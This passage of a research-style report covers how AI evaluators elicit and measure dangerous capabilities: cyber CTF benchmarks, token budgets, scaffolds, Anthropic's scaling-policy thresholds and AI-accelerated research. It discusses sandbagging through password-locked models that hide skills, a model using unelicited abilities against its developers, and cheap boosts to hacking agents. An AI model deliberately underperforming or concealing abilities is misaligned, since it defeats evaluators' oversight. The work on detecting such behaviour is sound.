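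Memorisation is the main reason to doubt the 95% solve rate. The agent sometimes submitted answers to other challenges, which suggests that some of the benchmark was in its training data. When Turtayev and colleagues told it to guess without solving anything, it got nine challenges right. Excluding those nine, the best agent still solved at least 72 of the other 76 (95%). This check can detect memorised answers but not memorised methods, so memorisation could still have raised the score.

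Palisade concluded that earlier studies had missed much of what models could do. This is well supported for GPT-4o. It is plausible for Gemini 1.0, but a weaker model might have made less use of the extra turns, and Turtayev and colleagues suspect that memorisation helped the GPT models more. By then the best models had saturated the benchmark, but researchers still use it for small models that run on local computers, as in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026).

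### What an attacker could add for $36

Attackers can also elicit more capability from a model. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025) tested how far someone could improve a hacking agent without outside knowledge or a stronger model. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, which anyone can download, and was evaluated on 36 InterCode-CTF challenges set aside for testing. It initially succeeded on 58% of single attempts. Eight hours of computing on one H100 chip, costing less than $36, raised that rate to above 81%.

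One study compared five ways to improve an agent's performance: letting it make more attempts, letting it take more turns per attempt, having it rewrite its own instructions after each failure, fine-tuning the model on its own successful runs, and having the model redesign the agent's workflow. Rewriting the instructions worked best at the budget tested. Fine-tuning on just 33 successful runs also helped on new challenges, but too much fine-tuning made the model's attempts more alike, so extra attempts helped less.

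Part of the 40% comes from comparing one attempt with several. The usual measure for this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an evaluator makes n runs and c of them succeed, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 3 successes in 12 runs, pass@1 is 25% and pass@5 is 84%.

Which measure belongs on the y-axis depends on the threat model. Someone trying to crack a stolen file can try as often as they like and will know when it opens, while someone guessing passwords on a login page may lock the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the two situations separately. They also recommend raising the number of attempts and turns until the score stops improving, and showing that it has.

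### Gains from post-training and from scaffolds

A model's developer has usually done a lot of elicitation before anyone else tests the model. METR (2024) tried to measure how much this work adds and how much more an outside team could add. It used 195 tasks, including programming, fixing servers and answering research questions. With the same simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded about 5% of the time, while the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, succeeded about 30% of the time. METR puts the gain at 26 percentage points, about as much as it got by switching its best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

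METR's own work added another 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Its best agent had more tools, and at each step it generated eight possible actions and took the one rated highest by a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so a more elaborate scaffold can lower the score.

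The 26 points may be too high because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model and had chosen some tasks that a GPT-4 agent could already sometimes complete. The 8 points may be too low because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited service, and OpenAI may have put less effort into the skills needed for dangerous-capability tests. The tasks were not tests of dangerous capabilities.

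An outside team gained 8 points on METR's tasks and 62 on InterCode-CTF, most likely because the baselines differed. METR's simple agent had a budget of 500,000 tokens per task, by which point its scores had levelled off, whereas Palisade's baseline cut the model off after 10 commands. METR's tasks also allowed only one submission, so repeated attempts couldn't raise the score. A competent but plain set-up may already capture most of the easy gains.

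Later results on METR's time horizon are consistent with this. Many people expected commercial scaffolds such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to beat METR's general-purpose ones, because the companies had tuned them for their own models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares them directly. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of resamplings of the data, and GPT-5 had a longer horizon with Codex in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

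One reason may be that companies build these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor only at the last step, and submitted it without trying another approach. METR says that its versions of both scaffolds were rough, and that OpenAI's coding version of GPT-5 might do better in Codex. It also found early signs that Opus 4.5 performs better with the simpler of METR's own two scaffolds and GPT-5 with the more complicated one, so using the same scaffold for every model may favour some models over others.

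METR also found no major improvement from the commercial scaffolds in earlier checks on a few other models. But these results all come from METR's own tasks, so an evaluator can't assume that the scaffold makes little difference on other tasks.

### Plotting the score against the token budget

An evaluator can plot the score against the token budget instead of choosing one budget. The agent runs until it succeeds or reaches a high limit, and the evaluator records how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. The height of the curve at 1 million tokens, for example, is the share of runs that had succeeded by then, so one set of long runs gives the whole curve.

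In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported results from AISI and Irregular, a security company, on how success rates change with the token budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, which would be a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If a developer had set its capability threshold at 20%, the model would be below it at 2 million tokens and above it at 50 million. If the pattern continued, reaching 50% would take about 650 million tokens, so testing quickly becomes expensive.

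McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended this AISI work to other subjects. On five benchmarks they compared scores at the budgets evaluators usually allow with scores at much larger ones, averaged over six models:

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
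| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough, since it rests on 12 problems and varied widely between models. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual token budgets were already large. HealthBench scores also barely changed with extra tokens, even though its usual budget is tiny.

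McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether the curves had flattened by the end, counting a curve as nearly flat if the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even the scores at that budget are lower bounds.

Some of the gains depended on letting the model submit repeatedly. The evaluators counted a run as a success if any of up to 999 submissions was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when it didn't. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks. Accepting any correct submission is often realistic for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked. It is less realistic when the result of a mistake appears late or not at all.

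The token budget also affects time horizons. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One of its simulated network attacks takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In AISI's mid-2026 briefing *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's 80% horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models at the time, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14.

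Newer models gained more from the higher token budget than older ones did, so the trend over the previous year was about 60% steeper at that budget. A doubling time of five months at the lower budget would become about three months at the higher one. A forecaster who holds the budget fixed to keep the comparison fair can therefore underestimate how fast a well-funded attacker's capability is growing. AISI now states the budget with its results. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes.

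A larger token budget doesn't always raise measured capability. METR worried that Claude Code had run out of tokens in its comparison, so it raised Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, but the preliminary time horizon hardly changed. AISI cites METR's results as a sign that its own cybersecurity findings may not carry over to all software work.

An agent that knows it has few tokens left may hurry to submit something, so the early part of a curve from long runs can understate what the same agent would do on a short budget. Evaluators also count tokens differently. An agent rereads its earlier work at every turn, and a count that includes the rereading is much larger. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) argues that, on a logarithmic axis, this choice moves a curve sideways without changing its shape. That is fine within one study, but 10 million tokens may represent different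 amounts of work in studies by different evaluators.

Irregular has proposed a unit that attackers would recognise, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget per run is small, because short runs rarely succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. The low point suggests a sensible budget for someone who wants the cheapest success. It doesn't show the most the model can do, which an evaluator needs to know when a single success would be catastrophic.

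### Compute-equivalent gain

Money or tokens can measure the effort spent during a test, but they don't provide a common unit for comparing a better prompt with a new tool. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed converting every improvement into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain.

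Suppose that a model trained with compute C scores p on a benchmark, and that an improvement such as a better prompt raises its score to p*. The evaluator estimates C′, the training compute that an unimproved model of the same family would need to score p*. The compute-equivalent gain is

C′ / C

One example is chain-of-thought prompting, which shows the model worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. Google trained versions of its PaLM model with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size. On a set of school mathematics problems, the smaller version with this prompt beat the larger version without it. The prompt therefore improved performance by at least as much as increasing training compute about ninefold (540/62). It needed no extra training, but the longer answers took up to ten times as much compute to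 produce.

Most of the improvements Davidson and colleagues studied raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning for them usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They therefore suggest a safety buffer, so that protections start before a model reaches the dangerous level.

The unit is convenient because it puts elicitation and model size on the same axis. An evaluator could say that a weak set-up made a model look like one trained with a tenth of the compute. But the number depends on the benchmark. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 at mathematics, although GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute. Toolformer gained almost nothing on translation, even though it had a translation tool. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning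 models* later estimated that reasoning training was equivalent to around 10 times as much training compute, with a range from 1 to 100 times.

The calculation also fails when no unimproved model reaches the improved score. In Palisade's tests, the best result with the baseline agent and one attempt was o1-preview's 49 challenges, while GPT-4o solved 79 with the improved agent, so C′ can't be determined. Davidson and colleagues leave out several agent scaffolds for a similar reason, since a bare language model can't do some of the tasks. Dangerous-capability evaluations often involve such tasks, so the measure is more useful for showing that elicitation gains are large than for judging how close a model is to a threshold.

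### Fine-tuning as a check

When a model fails a test, the evaluator wants to know whether the skill is missing or only hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues studied this using models that they knew had a hidden skill. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden skill by fine-tuning the model without the password.

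This often worked with very little data. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Examples from one type of problem also unlocked performance on others.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but stayed below its own hidden level, however many examples it saw. Even good examples did not fully restore its ability to explain errors in code. If the evaluators had only poor examples but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning (training that rewards better answers) usually recovered most of the skill, unless the examples were too poor.

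These results support fine-tuning as a routine check when a model fails a test. The evidence is weakest when the model's hidden skill exceeds that of the people writing the training examples, which is also when a mistake could be most serious. The main experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers had hidden the skills by fine-tuning, which may make them unusually easy to recover. Fine-tuning also doesn't measure what tools or a better scaffold would add. If a model deliberately underperformed in tests, any low score would be harder to trust, and fine-tuning is one of the few ways to look for that.

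### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

European rules now treat elicitation as part of a proper evaluation. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) helps companies show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Companies may also show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later.

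The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 of the Code, which requires companies that sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its evaluators. The elicitation must also match what likely misusers could do and how the company expects people to use the model. Examples of elicitation include adjusting the computing budget, scaffold, tools and prompts, and fine-tuning the model.

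The part about misusers is the more useful standard, because an evaluator can use a threat model to work out how much money, skill and access an attacker would have. By that standard, small token budgets are hard to defend in cybersecurity evaluations. In AISI's tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, which almost any attacker could afford.

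## Capability thresholds and safety buffers in Anthropic's scaling policy

Even when an evaluator elicits a model's abilities well, someone has to decide whether the result calls for action. In its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to adopt stronger safeguards when a model crossed a capability threshold, and to pause training if the safeguards weren't ready. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels for labs that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, its best model at the time, needed only ASL-2. Much of the policy described how Anthropic would tell when a later model needed ASL-3, which added stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model.

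### The thresholds as first worded

The policy dealt with catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic classed a model as ASL-3 if it met either a misuse or an autonomy criterion. A model met the misuse criterion if it would substantially increase the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. It met the autonomy criterion if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, which Anthropic defined as passing at least half of a set of tasks. A model also counted if it could meet either criterion after further fine-tuning or tool-building that cost less than 1% as much as its original training.

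Anthropic gave a number only for the autonomy threshold. For misuse, it planned to work from threat models to capabilities to measurable properties, much as Barnes described. It acknowledged disagreement at every step, including about which threat models were right and how much extra risk was meaningful.

The autonomy test had five placeholder tasks in programming, computer security and model fine-tuning, each meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic allowed about $1,000 of computing per attempt, roughly what it would pay an expert for eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that someone could easily improve on a 10% success rate. With five tasks, at least half means three. If the tries are independent and the tasks equally hard, the test behaves like this:

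| Success rate per try | Chance of passing one task | Chance of crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

This test is cautious, although it still has about a one-in-four chance of missing a model with a 10% success rate. It's much less clear what crossing the threshold means. Anthropic chose 50% as a conservative figure that would leave a safety buffer, but gave no calculation connecting passing three out of five tasks to the ability to survive in the real world.

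### Effective compute and the size of the buffer

Companies train models in large steps and thorough tests take time, so a model could become dangerous between two tests. Anthropic therefore intended its tests to trigger at a lower level of capability than the one it feared, aiming for a sixfold gap in effective compute.

Effective compute combines the gains from more training compute and from better methods into one measure. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defines a K-fold increase as the improvement on relevant tasks that would come from training the baseline model with K times as much compute. If a company doubles its training compute and its new methods get twice as much out of each unit, effective compute grows fourfold. The measure resembles the compute-equivalent gain of Davidson and colleagues, but covers all the differences between two models instead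 of one technique.

Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Suppose a model would trigger the tests at 10 units of effective compute and become dangerous at 60. If Anthropic tests it at 9.9 units, it just avoids triggering them, and the next test is due at 39.6 units. The model triggers the tests then, when its effective compute could still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before it became dangerous. If Anthropic tested only after every eightfold increase, the model would reach about 79 units before the next test and would already be dangerous.

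Anthropic also had to test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows by a factor of 1.8 in three months, so the three-month test is due before the fourfold rule applies. The fourfold rule matters more when growth is faster or when one large training run increases effective compute suddenly. At a hundredfold a year, effective compute quadruples in about three and a half months. Growing by the remaining factor of 1.5 then takes about one month, which is about as long as the 2024 policy allowed for testing and reaching a decision.

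Better elicitation could use up the buffer much faster. Suppose that just after a test someone found a technique worth at least a fivefold increase in training compute, like most of those that Davidson and colleagues studied. If training then added another factor of four, the combined increase would be at least twentyfold. Anthropic suggested tracking effective compute by how well a model predicts a set of test text, but a better scaffold would not change that measure.

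The 2024 policy measured effective compute on the pretrained model and counted post-training improvements separately, in months, because, Anthropic explained, it had no metric for their effect. Anthropic also lengthened the interval for these improvements from three months to six, because quarterly testing had forced its teams to prioritize frequency. The policy still called for some headroom in case someone improved a stolen or fine-tuned model after the test, but Anthropic said it was very difficult to estimate how much headroom was needed.

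### Rule-out tests and the burden of proof

The 2024 version turned the autonomy threshold into a checkpoint, a level that would prompt more testing and preparation instead of automatically requiring ASL-3. Anthropic replaced the five tasks with a broader test of whether a model could complete a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. It used this test as a way to rule out a new threshold, on automating AI research. A model that fails the test presumably can't do a researcher's whole job, though one that passes may still be far from being able to.

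Anthropic also stopped naming the decisive tests in advance. It had found that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Instead, its staff had to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. They had to map the likely threat models, show that the model lacked the skills those threats required, and try to elicit those skills with the resources a realistic attacker would have. They also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of testing.

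If the staff couldn't make this case, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The company foresaw that it might have to do this for a substantial period, while models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it couldn't rule out the risk. The policy no longer had a fixed sixfold buffer, though the company could order an earlier retest for a model just below a threshold.

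### What happened when models passed

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons, though it hadn't confirmed this. The safeguards included classifiers, separate models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous content.

Anthropic (2026) later described the result as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models had enough biological knowledge to pass most of the tests Anthropic could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic helped support a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous. More powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

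Anthropic's uncertainty about whether its models had crossed the capability thresholds was one reason for version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but it concluded that the uncertainty left it with only a weak case. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and future safeguards that might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

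In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic keeps capability thresholds but no longer tries to specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed them. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that uses all the evidence to argue how dangerous its models are. The policy also separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has the same main sections.

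Critics focused on the change to Anthropic's promise to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under version 3.0, Anthropic commits to delay only in certain situations. For example, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The AI publication Transformer headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses*, and Semafor, a news site, reported that Anthropic had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing development.

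The measurement problem is a good reason to stop relying on a fixed test, but not to drop the pause, since the 2024 policy already treated a model as over the threshold when results were uncertain. Anthropic's argument for dropping the pause was about competition. It may be right, but it would apply even if the evaluations were perfect. Anthropic argued that if one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do useful safety research.

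### What a threshold score leaves out

Suppose a model passes 30% of a large set of tasks, and the threshold is 50%. The missing 20 points don't show how close the model is to the threshold in effective compute, which was the unit of Anthropic's buffer. The answer depends on how steeply the score rises. The table below uses the S-shaped curve from the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the natural logarithm of effective compute as the measure of capability:

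| Slope of the curve | Growth in effective compute needed to reach 50% | Score after a fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.4 times | 46% |
| 1 | 2.3 times | 63% |
| 2 | 1.5 times | 87% |

If the curve is shallow, the model is still below the threshold at the next scheduled test, but if it is steep, the model crosses the threshold early and scores 87% by then. An evaluator could estimate the slope by running the same tasks on several earlier models, unless they all score near zero. This would give the distance to the test's threshold, but the distance from there to real danger would still be unknown.

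A failed test can also reflect poor elicitation. In one cybersecurity benchmark, a new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt success rate at exploiting a common type of software flaw from 5% to 71%. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite this result but think that poor elicitation matters less for misuse, because evaluators only have to elicit more than an attacker could. A model acting against its developers' wishes, however, might use abilities that human evaluators failed to elicit.

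Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, also from 2024, makes it clearer what passing a test means. DeepMind sets critical capability levels, at which it expects a model to need stronger protections, and runs early-warning evaluations designed to trigger before a model reaches them. Passing an early-warning test is a reason to investigate and prepare, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Anthropic's software checkpoint worked similarly, but its quick biology tests had no agreed next step that could establish whether a model was dangerous.

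DeepMind's approach still requires some estimate of how far the warning level is from the dangerous one. In 2024, DeepMind graded its models from 0 to 4 on most of its evaluations but did not decide in advance which grade would count as a warning, and some of the tests would have saturated well below 4. Barnett and Thiergart point out that DeepMind's framework and Anthropic's first policy discuss safety buffers explicitly, while Anthropic's 2024 policy and OpenAI's framework, which uses levels such as High and Critical, rely on them implicitly.

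### A model of detection lag

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) calculates how late evaluators might notice that a model has crossed a threshold, given an idealised set of tests. It assumes that danger lies on a single axis, y, that every test detects some level on it, and that tests never raise false alarms. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test has detected, so it can be too low but never too high.

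The model's main ingredient is the test sensitivity r(y), which is the rate at which the tests detect danger around level y. If the threshold is y* and the AI system has reached a higher level y₁, the chance that the evaluator hasn't noticed the crossing is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y₁

If r is constant, the chance of having missed the crossing is e to the power −r(y₁ − y*). For a system one unit past the threshold, that chance is 14% if r is 2 and 61% if r is 0.5.

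Bova and colleagues illustrated this with danger levels from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and AI systems that advance one unit per time step. They compared an evaluator whose tests are four times as sensitive as another's, then let both evaluators' sensitivity drop to 0.1 above level 6, as if neither had been able to build harder tests:

| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average lag if detected |
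|---|---|---|
| Sensitive at every level | close to zero | 0.5 steps |
| Less sensitive at every level | just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Sensitive up to level 6 | about 10% | just under 0.5 steps |
| Less sensitive up to level 6 | 40% | 1.27 steps |

The average lag is misleading on its own because it leaves out the crossings that nobody detects. The chance of missing the crossing altogether is a better guide. When the harder tests disappear, that chance quadruples for the less sensitive evaluator, but the average lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 because it omits the missed crossings.

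Moving the threshold above level 6, where there is little testing, raises the chance of missing a crossing to more than 80%. If all the tests were above level 6 instead, an evaluator with sensitive tests would eventually detect a crossing at level 5, but about one step later than with sensitive tests at every level, and with hardly any warning beforehand. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the level of current models and tests for more severe dangers. They add that an evaluator who starts late must spend more in less time for even a moderate chance of detecting the danger.

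The exact lags mean little because Bova and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration, did not try to estimate r for any real set of tests, and say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They also assume a single axis of danger, which real evaluators lack. The comparison between sets of tests is still useful, and it fits Anthropic's experience in biology. The quick tests were informative about weaker models, but once models passed them, Anthropic had few tests sensitive to the levels between general knowledge and a real ability to help someone make a weapon.

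### Whether the warning signs come first

A safety buffer also requires models to show some milder ability before the dangerous one. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) call these milder abilities precursor capabilities and list the conditions for using them as a warning. The precursor must be necessary for the dangerous capability, the tasks must measure it well, and evaluators must elicit it adequately. The gap between the two capabilities must be large enough, and the tests frequent enough, for someone to catch the precursor in time. Forecasters have to track everything that makes models more capable, including better data and algorithms as well as compute.

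The gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability could be smaller than expected. If the dangerous capability appears after a threefold increase in effective compute instead of a sixfold one, a developer that tests after every fourfold increase can miss the gap. More frequent tests would fix this, but they would not help if the dangerous capability appeared with the precursor or before it, because there would then be no warning. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that this could happen if some third factor produced both capabilities, or if a better elicitation method suddenly improved both. Tests on a finished model could still stop its release to people who might misuse it, but they might come too late if the danger lay in training the model or using it inside the company.

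The assumption is more plausible for some pairs of capabilities than for others. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write code with a sophisticated hidden flaw. Similarly, a model will probably manage two-to-eight-hour software tasks before it can automate a researcher, because the researcher's job contains many of those tasks. It is much harder to name a precursor for an attack that no human has thought of, because the attack might require none of the skills on the evaluators' list.

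Barnett and Thiergart conclude that nobody can currently justify the precursor assumption rigorously. That seems right, but precursor tests can still be useful. Anthropic had the opposite problem in biology, where its models passed the early tests before it had good evidence that they were dangerous. That evidence covers only one domain and a few generations of models, so it can't show that warnings will always come first. A developer that relies on a buffer should at least say why it expects the precursor to appear first and how large it thinks the gap is.

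### The case for thresholds

As with the two suites of tasks at the beginning, a threshold needs only a cutoff in the right place, not a complete scale of capability. When nobody knows where that place is, a developer can set the cutoff low and accept some unnecessary precautions. With Opus 4, for example, Anthropic had no measure of how far the model was from the danger level, but its rule still determined what it should do.

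Thresholds also commit a developer before it has a finished model and a strong commercial reason to release it. Anthropic says that the policy pushed it to build better safeguards, including the classifiers, and that applying ASL-3 was feasible at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. Despite their doubts, Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluation results can serve as coordination points, or shared evidence that people can use to build support for new rules.

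A developer's commitments matter more than the tests it names. Anthropic replaced its tests in 2024 and still applied stronger safeguards in 2025, because it had promised to do so whenever it couldn't show that a model was below the threshold. But a company can revise a voluntary promise. The 2023 policy required only that the board approve changes and that Anthropic publish them before they took effect, and it allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency.

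Regulation could make the commitment harder to withdraw. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that independent experts review them. Development would have to stop if a model crossed a predefined red line, or if the developer couldn't justify its assumptions. Like Anthropic's 2024 policy, this would place the burden of proof on the developer. If it applied to every developer, it would also answer Anthropic's objection that pausing alone lets less careful competitors set the pace.

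## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

If models start to improve faster, a safety buffer will run out sooner, so a testing schedule that is safe now may no longer be safe.

AI systems that do AI research could cause this kind of speed-up, because each better model would help build the next one. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system would design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says this has not happened yet and is not inevitable, but warns that it might increase the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Even a milder acceleration would leave less time to test each model and prepare safeguards for the next.

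Anthropic's scaling policy includes a threshold for AI research, which is met when AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. The 2024 version expressed a similar idea in terms of effective compute. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year on average between 2018 and 2024, so two years of progress in one year would mean growth of 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold.

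### What a doubling of the pace means

A claim that the pace of research has doubled only makes sense on a y-axis where steady research produces a straight line. That excludes METR's time horizon plotted in hours, which rises exponentially. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, or on a logarithmic chart of time horizons, doubling the pace would make the line twice as steep. But the line would also steepen if index points became easier to gain higher up the scale, so the dispute over whether equal steps represent equal progress matters here.

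Attributing the speed-up to AI is harder. The quantity of interest is

pace with AI's help / pace the same company would have had without it

Evaluators can estimate the top of this fraction, the actual pace of progress, from the scores of successive models. The bottom, the pace without AI, is a counterfactual, because nobody can observe Anthropic in 2026 with the same researchers, chips and ideas but no Claude. Anthropic's pace a year or two earlier is an imperfect substitute, because the company has since bought more chips, hired more people and had new ideas.

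Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Mythos Preview. The model's system card, the document Anthropic published about its tests and risks, is quoted in andsoitis's thread on the forum Hacker News. It compared the earlier and later slopes of a capability index and found that the slope had increased, by an amount that varied a lot with the data and method. An increase caused by AI speeding up AI research would have looked the same on the index, but Anthropic traced this one to specific advances that human researchers had made without meaningful help from the models then available.

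### Anthropic's measures side by side

Anthropic published several other figures in 2026. They seem to describe very different amounts of progress:

| Measure | Earlier value | Later value | Who or what rates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Software that traces who wrote each line |
| Speed-up on a training-code task | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 | A timer and fixed correctness checks |
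| Share of research work that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Claude agents |
| Dramatic acceleration attributable to AI | – | Threshold not crossed, July 2026 | Anthropic's overall judgment |

The code figure is the share of lines merged into Anthropic's production codebase that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and other automatic tools produced some of the rest. But the figure doesn't measure how valuable the lines are. The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

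In the training-code task, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Anthropic warns against reading the result of 52 as a speed-up of real training, because it depends heavily on how much the original code can be improved.

METR found much smaller gains in a test that left much less room for improvement. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a community project in which people have long worked to train a language model faster. According to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, people had been gaining about 1% at a time, at an estimated cost of $2,500 per gain. With a computing budget of up to $10,000, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained 1% to 1.5%. Anthropic's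 test used different models, but the starting code probably explains most of the difference in results. A company's own training code is likely to resemble the speedrun more than Anthropic's test, since its engineers already have every reason to optimise it.

The third measure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* defines the two levels that matter most here. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of Anthropic's research work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

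Claude did the rating. According to The Wall Street Journal, as relayed in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (Vlădescu, 2026), one agent identified about 15,000 research activities by searching internal messages and documents, another investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a third placed each on the scale. Language models can apply a rubric to far more records than people could, but they may misjudge how much a researcher contributed, especially if the researcher did the thinking away from the keyboard.

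The scale is ordinal, so the jump to 26% is hard to interpret even if every rating is right. Many activities could have been just below AL4 in the spring because a researcher still had to intervene a couple of times. A slightly better model could move them all to AL4 at once, much as a small rise in the success rate per step can suddenly turn failures into passes.

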